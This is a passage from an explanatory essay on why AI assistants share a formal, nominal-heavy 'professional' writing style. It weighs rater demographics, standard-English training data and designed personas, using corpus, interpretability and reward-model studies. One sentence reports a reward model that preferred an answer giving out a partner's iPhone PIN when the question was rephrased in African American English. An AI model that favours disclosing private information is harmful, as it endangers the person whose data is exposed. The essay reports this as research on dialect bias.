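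OpenAI also chose raters partly for their taste. Candidates ranked sets of answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, and the researchers looked for an average score of six out of seven. The preferences that reached the model therefore came from raters who largely agreed with the researchers about what makes a good answer.

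Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, according to the published excerpt of the instructions for their final evaluations. Under helpfulness, the excerpt lists "writing in clear language" and avoiding long or rambling answers. It also includes sensitivity to international readers, so that "football" shouldn't automatically mean the American game. It has no rule about grammar, spelling or which English to prefer. The strongest hint about style is in the advice on borderline cases, where raters are to consider which answer they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". The rating form also had a box to tick when an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

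That advice describes a register. Filipino and American graduates may write quite differently to their friends, but both know how customer service is supposed to sound. Raters who followed the advice would have favoured a polite, tidy, slightly impersonal manner, whatever English they spoke at home.

Juzek and Ward suggest another way raters could affect the assistant's voice without passing on their own English. Tired and badly paid raters may not have time to check what an answer says, so they may reward words that look like signs of quality. A word such as "intricate" would then spread because it impresses raters in a hurry, whatever English they speak. Their small experiment on raters' word preferences was inconclusive. The InstructGPT raters don't fit these conditions well, since almost nine in ten of those surveyed felt fairly paid.

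Conditions elsewhere have been much worse. Juzek and Ward cite Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that nearly everyone Koebler spoke to on a visit to Kenya had done data work or content moderation, or knew somebody who had. Such workers often earn only a few dollars a day. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now an official of the Kenyan Data Labelers Association, used to spend eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame, then work a second shift as the human behind AI sex chatbots, switching characters when prompted by an algorithm. Arends and Cleary's investigation of recruitment, carried out for the news organisation Africa Uncensored, describes workers racing to claim small tasks that produce training data for language models.

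African workers are still part of the industry, but much of their work can't affect how an assistant writes. Describing video frames, for example, doesn't affect whether a chatbot says "delve". Hern's theory depends on people who write or rank the chatbot's answers. Even people who write for a living in this industry don't necessarily write as themselves, as with Asia, whose messages had to sound like somebody else's.

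### Professionals and scoring criteria

Another group of workers, including writers, doctors and lawyers, has grown alongside them. In *The write stuff*, George (2024) described writing for an AI company every week alongside novelists, academics and freelance journalists. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, places doctors, lawyers and social workers in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the best-paid specialists on such platforms get $150 an hour or more.

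If assistants take on the English of the people who train them, this change should affect how they sound. A model that learned from lawyers and consultants should sound more like a legal opinion or a consultant's memo, and less like the English people associate with Lagos or Nairobi. It should also sound more American if most of the new workers live in the United States. On Olang's account, the basic manner should change little, because the training text still contains the formal prose.

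The work has also changed, which complicates the prediction. Many professionals now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*, an analyst firm's account of the data company Surge AI, contrasts this with the older method of picking the better of two answers. Surge's experts define success on a task, and developers can use the resulting rubric to test and train a model. Fortune (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Mercor, whose contractors help write the tasks and rubrics for an index that tests models on medicine, law, consulting and investment banking.

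With a rubric, raters score separately the qualities that a comparison combines into one judgement. For the question about whales, a biologist might award one point for saying that whales have no gills and another for saying that they come up to breathe. The formal answer, the casual one and the one with "don't have no gills" would all get full marks. A rater picking a favourite could easily have ranked the last one lower. So rubrics should reduce the preference for any particular style, unless their writers include style among the criteria.

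Experts who write rubrics may well shape the model's style without thinking of it as style. A lawyer's rubric might give points for mentioning exceptions, and a doctor's for advising the patient to see someone in person. Each point has a practical reason, but together they would make the model sound like a careful professional covering every possibility. The lawyer's own phrasing would leave hardly any trace, because the model would never train on the lawyer's prose.

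Some contractors judge style directly. Fowler, a screenwriter who wrote *I Work in Hollywood*, took on twenty contracts in eight months, and her work included deciding whether a chatbot's tone was natural, flat, affected or annoying. Longreads quotes her on typing rubrics for companies that hired her for seven projects and dismissed her from them between February and April 2026. People who write television dialogue presumably dislike "delve", so their judgments should push assistants towards plainer, more conversational English. That would be a form of rater influence, but it would come mostly from their professional sense of how characters talk, not from the variety of English they speak themselves.

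Companies can also do without human raters for part of the work. Teaching slides from AAPOR (2026), the American association of opinion researchers, list crowdworkers, experts, graduate students and language models such as GPT-4 and Claude as current labelers of training data. The slides also warn of automation bias, because people who check a model's suggested labels tend to accept them.

Using models as raters would make the voice more stable, because a model that learned its preferences from one group of people can apply them to its successor's answers long after those people have lost their jobs. If Nigerian raters did give an assistant a tendency to use formal English, closing Remotasks to Nigeria wouldn't necessarily have removed it, and a comparison like Chooi's could miss the influence. Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment, in which researchers would train identical base models on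 the same example answers and then have raters from different English-speaking countries judge the results.

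## The view that the voice belongs to a kind of writing and a designed character

On a third view, the default assistant's voice belongs to a kind of writing, and to a character that a company has designed, rather than to any group of people. Similarly, letters from a bank sound much alike whether their writers grew up in Lagos, Manila or Ohio, because employees learn how to write such letters and keep their own way of talking for other occasions.

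Educated Americans don't usually say "delve" in conversation, and raters from several countries seem to have favoured a manner that few of them would use with friends. Both of the other views have difficulty explaining these facts, but they are unsurprising if the voice comes from a job and not from a group of people.

### Grammar that occurs together

Most of the evidence about the writing comes from multidimensional analysis, a method the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 23 registers and looked for features that rise and fall together. Stories, for example, contain many past-tense verbs and many third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique that identifies such groups of features, Biber found six groups and interpreted each as a dimension, such as narrative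 versus non-narrative.

A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₆₇f₆₇

Each *f* is how often a feature occurs in the text, and each *w* is a weight, which can be negative, for how strongly that feature belongs to the dimension. The dimension that matters most for assistants runs from involved to informational. Chat full of "you" and verbs such as "believe" scores high on it, and prose with many nouns scores low.

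Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used Biber's features to compare models' writing with people's. They took 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first piece, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second piece.

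| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The whale surfaces, *drawing in air*. | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That whales breathe air* is well known. | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | the *extraction* of oxygen | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | *lungs and blowhole* | 1.9 times |
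| Agentless passive | The whale *was seen*. | about half |

Llama 3's assistant versions showed the same tendencies on the first four features, while their base models were much closer to the human authors. A program given only the feature counts misclassified 4 per cent of the models' texts as human.

A sentence by Llama 3 70B that begins "These schemes can help to reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" shows how these features work together. Somebody cuts down trees, destroys habitats and pollutes, but the sentence turns all three actions into nouns. Nouns don't need a subject, so the sentence leaves out the people responsible. Nouns are also easy to combine, so "habitat" can go in front of "destruction", and the whole list can be the object of "reduce".

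The sentence continues with "while also promoting sustainable consumption patterns". The participle "promoting" adds a second claim without a new subject or a tense. "Consumption" is a fourth action turned into a noun, and it joins "sustainable" in front of "patterns". In conversation, someone might say, "If this works, people will cut down fewer trees, wreck fewer habitats, pollute less and buy stuff that does less harm." That is also Standard English and only four words longer, but it names people as the ones acting. The speaker also makes a prediction, whereas a writer who uses "can help to" commits to very little.

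Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT-3.5 avoided passives and adverbs, and noted that advice on formal writing often discourages both. The scarcity of passives makes the prose look more like the work of someone closely following a style guide than that of a stiff, bureaucratic writer.

Their study also illustrates how little the style can vary. They compared 50 argumentative essays by college students and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts on the same topics by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. The students and the Wikipedia contributors wrote quite differently from each other. ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries were both close to the Wikipedia entries in density of information, even though the essay prompt told it to pretend to be a college student. Only two of the 50 most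 common words in the human texts were content words ("people" and "other"), compared with 18 in ChatGPT's texts, starting with "ethical".

With a plainer request for a college essay, ChatGPT wrote essays that differed more from its encyclopedia entries, though still less than human essays differed from human-written entries.

"Encyclopedic" describes the style only roughly. One dimension, with nominalizations and coordinated phrases at one end and adverbs and passives at the other, separated ChatGPT from both the students and the Wikipedia contributors. Dentella and colleagues say that earlier research on human registers had rarely found this pattern. If no human register matches, the voice is hard to assign to a human group, but the "kind of writing" it belongs to is also partly one that assistants have created.

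Newer models have similar habits. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, gave seven open-weight models a description of a situation, such as who was talking and about what, and had them write conversations, research introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. The models used more nominalizations and participial clauses than people in all five registers, except when two Qwen models wrote stories. Their texts varied less than human ones in every register except conversation, where they varied more but were all less involved than real speakers. Including up to three human examples in the prompt sometimes helped, but no model came within the normal range of human writing.

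In these studies, researchers asked for writing other than ordinary answers to questions and measured how much of the assistant's manner remained. It seems to remain in everyday use as well. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, whereas people revising essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5 per cent.

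### A shared manner and separate habits

If the voice belongs to a kind of writing, different companies' assistants should sound broadly alike. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested 16 models on passages of contemporary British English, again by having them continue a text. Human authors don't keep to one style throughout a text either, so the measure takes that into account:

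shift = average of (author's second part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (author's second part − author's first part)

They calculated this for each of Biber's six dimensions. Most models shifted in the same directions, from involved to informational writing and towards more explicit reference, which means spelling out places and times where a person might just write "here" or "then". The size of the shift varied widely, and some models matched the human authors closely. Models from the same company usually didn't group together, although they did in Nieth and colleagues' comparison of open-weight models.

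ChatGPT and Gemini do differ in their choice of individual words. In the *Scientific American* article *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared hundreds of their short texts about diabetes. Gemini used the phrase "high blood sugar" 158 times, and ChatGPT used it 25 times. Gemini used "blood glucose levels" only once.

Rudnicka also applied a standard test for disputed authorship, which measures how far apart texts are in their use of common words. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from the rest of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's, a gap that would normally indicate two authors. More recently, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews written by six models fell into separate clusters.

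These results are compatible because assistants share a dense, explicit way of building sentences but differ in the phrases they use most. The companies' separate choices in training probably explain why one assistant writes "glucose" and another "sugar", which a general preference for educated English can't explain.

A company's instructions can also change a model's grammar. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long text that, according to a leak, ChatGPT received before every conversation in November 2023. The text begins with the statement that the model is ChatGPT. With this text in place, GPT-3.5's style grouped with that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o rather than with its own style under a short instruction.

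### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues argue that training refines one of a base model's many characters, the Assistant, a view they call the persona selection model. On this view, training on an answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. People who used those bird names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, so training on the names made the model answer other questions like someone from that time.

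The assistant's register could have arisen the same way. If developers reward accurate, courteous and well-organised answers, the most likely author of such answers is a professional of some kind, and professionals write nominalizations, so nobody would have to ask for them. This is an inference, since most of the evidence for the persona selection model concerns things like malice, honesty and expressions of emotion, not grammar.

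More direct evidence that the Assistant resembles a professional comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied three open-weight models. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, including editors, jesters and oracles, under five different instructions. The researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, over each role's answers. This gave every role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

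In all three models, the main direction had figures such as bards, bohemians and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers, consultants and analysts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering all the roles, the model answering as itself (the default) was only 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The researchers found the main direction without using the default answers, so the result isn't circular.

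The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays other roles. It points in much the same direction as the main component. The roles closest to the default Assistant vary somewhat between models, but include "generalist" in all three. The closest traits differ more. Gemma's Assistant is calm and methodical, Qwen's is pensive and earnest, and Llama's is patient and diplomatic.

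Lu and colleagues then pushed the models along the axis by adding to their activations. Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model, even when its instructions cast it as an economist. When pushed away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose when pushed much harder. This is the best evidence that the character and the style are connected, because the researchers changed only the model's position on the axis and the prose changed too.

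The professional character seems to exist before a model becomes an assistant. Lu and colleagues had two base models complete openings such as "My job is to". When they pushed the models towards the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling.

This doesn't show that the axis controls grammatical details. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers, and syntax includes the use of nominalizations and participles.

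Companies also design the character. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, which Marks and colleagues describe as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant. Fiction offers many bad examples, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000, and few characters who are comfortable with being switched off. Training is supposed to bring out the new archetype. On this account, people created Claude's manner roughly as a novelist creates a character, and it doesn't have to match the way they talk themselves.

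### Whether a professional can be nobody in particular

Consultants, reviewers, analysts and lawyers have usually been to university, and these jobs are easier to enter with well-off parents. The roles near the Assistant also closely resemble the professional communicators whom Milroy credits with shaping the standard. A critic can therefore accept all the evidence about register and character and still argue that the voice comes from educated speakers of the standard.

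The character does sometimes acquire a social position when a model fills in the details. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model was apparently describing an office worker.

Assistants also have tastes, and people use taste, among other things, to guess each other's background. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) looked for cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the most popular one, and found 144 in a first round. For example, Fable kept choosing gouda as its cheese.

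But these tastes aren't much like a person's. When the researchers asked for the answers in JSON, a format for passing data between programs, many of the models' unusual favourites changed to the common answer, and some models gained new unusual favourites. A person who grew up eating gouda wouldn't start to prefer cheddar because the answer had to go on a form. The blazer is also weak evidence, because it shows what the model associates with a person doing business, not where its ordinary prose comes from.

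The more serious reply is that professional writing isn't the native language of any class, although it has prestige and some people get far more practice at it. Assistants also don't write quite like the professionals they resemble. Reinhart and colleagues found the word "tapestry" in 23 per cent of GPT-4o's texts, and the model used it at 155 times the human rate.

The critic is right that the voice isn't neutral, and anyone who defends it as "just professional" overlooks how people become professionals. But that doesn't show that the voice belongs to those people. The study of the axis can't settle the question, because the roles it reports are mostly jobs, temperaments and imaginary beings. It can place the Assistant near a consultant, but it can't show whether the consultant comes from Boston or Lagos.

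### How much the style moves with the user

The default can shift during a conversation. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for coding or editing help kept the models close to the Assistant end of the axis. Talk about a user's emotional troubles, or about whether the model is conscious, moved them away. The models' position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A request for a particular author's voice could also shift it.

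Some tasks need a personal voice more than others. In *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, Reinhart's co-author David West Brown told Carnegie Mellon's Johndrow that a doctor's notes have to be accurate but needn't sound like the doctor. A job application that has to stand out does need a personal voice.

In *It's How You Ask*, a study at Johns Hopkins University, Van Koevering and Field (2026) collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways. One version used features that earlier research had found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features or replaced them with ones more common among men. They then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three open-weight models.

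For emails and job applications, most of the models answered the woman-associated requests in plainer language with shorter words. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also less formal for all three kinds of document. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and similar words, so it partly measures the same dense style as register analysis. Ordinary differences in how people ask can evidently make the replies more or less dense.

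Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were copying the tone of the request. A request's formality explained only 3.7 per cent of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails. For measures of complexity, such as readability, the request explained at most 34 per cent. Adding "Sign off as" and a typically male or female name made virtually no difference, so the models were responding to the wording and not to a stated gender.

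Part of the effect may have a less troubling explanation. In the paper's example, one user tells the model to compose an email, and the other suggests that they compose it together. In the second reply, the model says it would be happy to help and explains where to begin before offering a draft. That chatty opening would lower the formality of the whole reply even if the two emails were equally formal. A user who copied only the email might lose little.

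The woman-associated requests contained 7 to 60 times as many polite expressions, but the politeness of the replies hardly changed. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the kind of document determines how polite a model's writing is. They suggest training models to base formality on the document too, so that it suits the person who will read the email rather than the person who asked for it.

Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that slang or British spelling could in theory also change the replies. The study didn't test either, but the idea is plausible because Zhou and colleagues got weaker answers when second-language writers' English was weaker.

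## Where in training the voice arises

If the default voice belongs to educated speakers of standard English, the base model should already have much of it, because it learned from books, news sites and encyclopedias written largely in that English. Later training might strengthen the voice but wouldn't need to create it.

If the rater view is right, a base model should lack the voice. The voice should appear only after the model is trained on example answers written by workers, as Hern supposed, or on workers' choices between answers, as Willison supposed. Raters should like the words the assistant favours, and if the voice reflects the raters' English, raters from other countries should like those words less.

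If the voice comes from a kind of writing and a designed character, a base model should be able to produce it but not use it by default. The vocabulary, grammar and layout should appear at about the same time, once training settles which character the model plays, and where the raters live should have little effect.

The rater view and the character view both predict a big difference between a base model and the finished assistant, so distinguishing them requires evidence about individual stages of training and about the raters.

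### Base models and the assistants made from them

Outside researchers can compare a base model with its assistant version only when the developer releases both, as Meta does for Llama. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compares such pairs using the openings of 500 human texts, divided equally among student essays, news, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. The base models continued each opening, while the researchers asked the assistant versions to write on the same subject, starting with the same words. They then ran the results through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5 per cent of the assistants' texts but only 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent respectively.

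Machines wrote all of these texts, so most of what the detectors detected must have come from training after the base stage. The detectors were probably trained on assistants' writing, so they are good at recognising it but don't help explain what distinguishes it.

Some of the gap came from the different requests. When the researchers gave the base and assistant versions of three models the same raw openings to continue, the assistants' detection rates were still 31, 51 and 90 points higher. The researchers also compared the new texts with an archive of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the base models' texts shared longer runs of words with the archive than the assistants' texts did.

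Studies of grammar support the same conclusion. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3's base models wrote much more like people than its assistants did. In Milička and colleagues' benchmark, the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human authors most closely. They also compared GPT-3.5's base and assistant versions and found that training as an assistant changed informational writing little but fiction a good deal.

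Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that training as an assistant is responsible for the voice. The study compared how often models and people used 24 features, including headings, bullet points and stock phrases. It found no statistically significant difference between base models and assistants across four pairs, although the assistants averaged 33 times the human rate and the base models 7 times. A test on only four pairs could easily miss a real difference when the rates vary so widely, with one assistant using headings about 2,100 times as often as people.

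Another of Mahapatra's figures fits the rater view less well. The base version of Llama 3.1 used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human texts, the highest rate of any model he measured, although no rater had yet judged its answers. The phrase is so rare in human writing that a few repetitive outputs could produce that ratio. The web also contained plenty of ChatGPT's prose by the time Meta released the model. A recent base model may therefore have picked up the voice from older assistants, in which case it isn't a clean baseline for measuring what later training adds.

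Mahapatra explains this by noting that people mostly ask assistants to explain things. Explanations in the training text tend to be formal and full of headings, so the model draws on that part of what it has learned. This fits the idea that the voice is a register. But it can't fully explain the voice, because assistants still sounded more like assistants than base models did when both continued the same openings.

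The way a company trains a model can also reduce features that people associate with AI. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words of essays, and the assistant version used none in about 9,200. Headings, bullet points and similar formatting fell from 28 instances to 5. These counts are tiny and come from ten essay topics.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which anyone can download, and their habits may differ from those of commercial assistants. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a construction that commercial models overuse in Mandarin. People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Twelve open models, at various stages of training, ranged from 0 to 1.4, and ten stayed below 0.5. Comparing the open models' stages therefore can't show at what stage of training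 commercial models acquired this particular habit.

### Example answers or preferences

A few developers also release the versions in between, which lets researchers compare training on example answers with training on preferences. The detector study used these to look for the style inside the models. It averaged each model's activations before and after training as an assistant and treated the difference as a direction, much as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. For most of the assistants, removing that direction during writing made the detectors rate the text as considerably less machine-written. Removing random directions had little effect.

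The text stayed mostly relevant and readable, but it tended to lose its headings and polished phrasing together. This is good evidence for the character view, which predicts that the parts of the assistant's manner are connected.

The direction contains more than register, however. In one failed case, a Llama essay on Chinese values lost its academic tone and some of its standard grammar, with phrases such as "that's change". Some models may store formality and standard grammar close together, though one essay is weak evidence for this.

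For Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, removing the direction had the greatest effect on the version trained only on example answers. After preference training, removing it had almost no effect except in news articles. Detectors still flagged 99 per cent of the final model's texts, so the style was still present and had only become harder to remove this way. The difference between the versions therefore doesn't show that the example answers created the style. OLMo 3, a model from the same developer, didn't show the same pattern. The researchers say they can't identify which part of the training is responsible.

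Even a clear finding that the voice comes from example answers might not explain its origin, because many open models learned from the output of other assistants. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) lists the training sources for several of them. Tülu 2, an earlier model in the series, was trained partly on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and on answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences used to train Tülu 2 and two other assistants in the study. Such models could have copied the voice from OpenAI's models with no human rater in between, which leaves open how OpenAI's models acquired it.

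### The words that raters reward

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared how often a base model and its assistant version used individual words. They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and Instruct (assistant) versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue each first half. Each version produced more than two million words. The table gives some of the words that increased most from base to Instruct, in uses per million.

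| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The base model used "nuanced" only once or twice, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable, but a jump to around a hundred uses isn't chance. The increase in "radar" is probably an accident, because several abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject.

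Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model. All but one were also more common in Instruct's continuations than in the second halves the scientists wrote. A model that had only learned to write like a scientist wouldn't use these words more than scientists do.

They think preference training is the most likely cause. Instruct was also trained on example answers and safety data, which they set aside because nobody had shown that either leads to overused words. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the comparison can't confirm it.

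Their next step was to find out whether people actually prefer the words. They gave each word a score based on its percentage increase:

score = (Instruct rate − base rate) ÷ base rate × 100 ÷ 1,000

An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Secondly" rose from 6.1 to 103.4 uses per million, an increase of about 1,600 per cent, so it scores 1.6. "Of" rose by 2 per cent and scores almost nothing, while "nuanced" scores 8.3.

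Llama Instruct then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward discarded every version containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words from their earlier study, because those words had become notorious. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of versions of similar length, in which one version scored 7.2 on average and the other 1.7. Instruct wrote both versions in the assistant's style, so the pairs tested for a preference for certain words within that style, not for the style itself.

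Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is an official or widely used language, because AI companies often hire raters in such places. Ninety per cent were from Africa. Participants chose the abstract they preferred overall in each of 25 pairs, 20 of which counted towards the result. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8 per cent of the participants, most of them for missing instructions hidden in the text to check that they were reading. The rest chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4 per cent of the time.

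This preference is very small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. According to a simple test, chance would rarely produce such a split, but that test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the test they report from it compares 52.4 per cent with zero instead of with 50. The model's figures imply a margin of error of about three points either way, so participants may have had no preference at all.

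If the preference is real, training could turn it into something much larger. Under the formula for reward models, a 52.4 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 in score. The learning algorithm raises the assistant's scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. If two answers were equally likely at the start, the ideal result of this training is

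probability of A ÷ probability of B = e^(lead ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the preferred answer becomes 2.6 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.02, it becomes about 120 times as likely. So raters who can barely choose between two answers could produce an assistant that almost always writes the same one. The reward model would first have to detect such a faint preference among all the other reasons people have for choosing an answer, which takes a great many comparisons. Juzek and Ward cite research on bold type and emoji in which slight differences in preference had large effects on a model's output.

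The results for "nuanced" don't fit this account well. It was the word that increased most, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5 per cent when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants and put them off.

Juzek and Ward had the same difficulty with "delve" in their earlier study. They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts written by GPT-3.5, one with words that ChatGPT overuses and one without them. Participants had no significant preference overall, but when "delve" was in the first sentence, they chose the version without the overused words about 58 per cent of the time. By then people had been joking about the word online for months, so the results can't show how raters felt about "delve" in 2022, before it became a sign of ChatGPT.

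Neither experiment had a comparison group, such as American or British raters. If Americans also chose the high-scoring abstracts 52.4 per cent of the time, the preference would probably come from the task, since people skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If they didn't, the raters' background would matter, though not necessarily their variety of English. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so the preference could be generational.

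Juzek and Ward had to exclude the least attentive participants, which makes the skimming explanation harder to test. They also paid participants the equivalent of $15 an hour, far more than many raters earn.

Other languages provide another test of the idea that the words come from Nigerian or any other variety of English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that in several languages, the words models use more than people do include ones for emphasis, importance and care. A regional habit of English is unlikely to explain a tendency to call things important in several languages. A model could have learned the habit in English and carried it over, but that habit would be a way of presenting information, which belongs to register.

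### Standard English before the raters choose

The increased use of words such as "nuanced" doesn't explain why the assistant uses Standard English, because the plainer words they replace are also Standard English. The evidence on that question starts with the base model.

A model learns from a text by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. In nine base models, Yang found that the standard English and African American English versions of the same reasoning problem called for less similar adjustments than two unrelated documents in standard English. The models' difficulty with African American English therefore begins before any rater is involved. It continues afterwards, and Yang found no single stage of training that accounts for it.

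Ryan and colleagues tested how training after the base model stage affects performance on different varieties of English, using models that are now several generations old. Speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English played a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word and the other guesses it, and the models had to guess the word from the transcripts. Base models were right about 5 to 8 per cent of the time for all three groups. After Mistral, one of the base models, was trained on example answers, its accuracy rose by 29 points on the American games, 20 on the Nigerian and 15 on the Indian. Across the assistants, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training usually changed little, although in one model it produced a further significant gain for American English.

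The base models failed at nearly every game, so their scores could not differ much between groups even if they understood some groups better than others. The study measured how well models understand people rather than how the models write, but it shows that training on example answers can favour American users even when no one has chosen between two answers.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about preferences. It tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, then converted all the texts into African American English using fixed rules for grammar and spelling. Every model became less accurate at picking the better answer, by about 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"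 but preferred the answer that gave out the number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also gave higher average scores to the standard version of an answer than to the converted one. Mire and colleagues measure the difference with *d*, the average gap in scores relative to how much the gap varies. It ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. The preference was nearly as strong when the user's own message was in African American English. Mire and colleagues conclude that the models steer conversations towards the standard and that their implied persona is white.

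The result was different for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in African American English paired with standard versions. For these pairs, *d* ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher on average and eleven scored the African American English texts higher, though the difference wasn't significant for two of the eleven.

Problems with the test texts seriously weaken the conclusion that reward models penalise African American English itself. The converted texts were artificial. Linguistics students who speak the variety checked the spelling rules and rated the results 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one converted answer has "uploat" for "upload". The reward models may have been penalising what looked like mistakes. The tweets were real, but they came without a prompt, and reward models are trained to score answers to questions. Yang's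 newer tests don't settle the matter, because single words found only in African American English got higher scores than standard ones, while the scores for whole problems depended on the task and the model.

There is good evidence that reward models work less well on text converted by rules into African American English, and that they score standard answers higher than converted ones. We don't know whether they would also give a lower score to a natural, well-written answer in African American English. To find out, researchers would need speakers of the variety to write answers to real questions.

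A bias in a reward model also doesn't necessarily reach the assistant. Ryan and colleagues gave the reward model behind an assistant called Starling 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its rankings of the countries closely resembled Americans' opinions in Gallup polls. Starling's own rankings did not resemble the reward model's and stayed close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues think this happened because such questions hadn't come up during preference training.

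Every answer has a style, so a preference about style should have many chances to take effect. But a reward model can only score the answers it gets. If an assistant has already learned from example answers in standard English, it will rarely produce "a whale don't have no gills", so a preference against double negatives will have almost no effect. It will often produce one answer with "nuanced" and another without, so a preference for that word can take effect. Preference training is therefore more likely to exaggerate the assistant's use of certain standard English words than to make it use standard English in the first place. This is an inference from how the training works, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

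### How the three views fare

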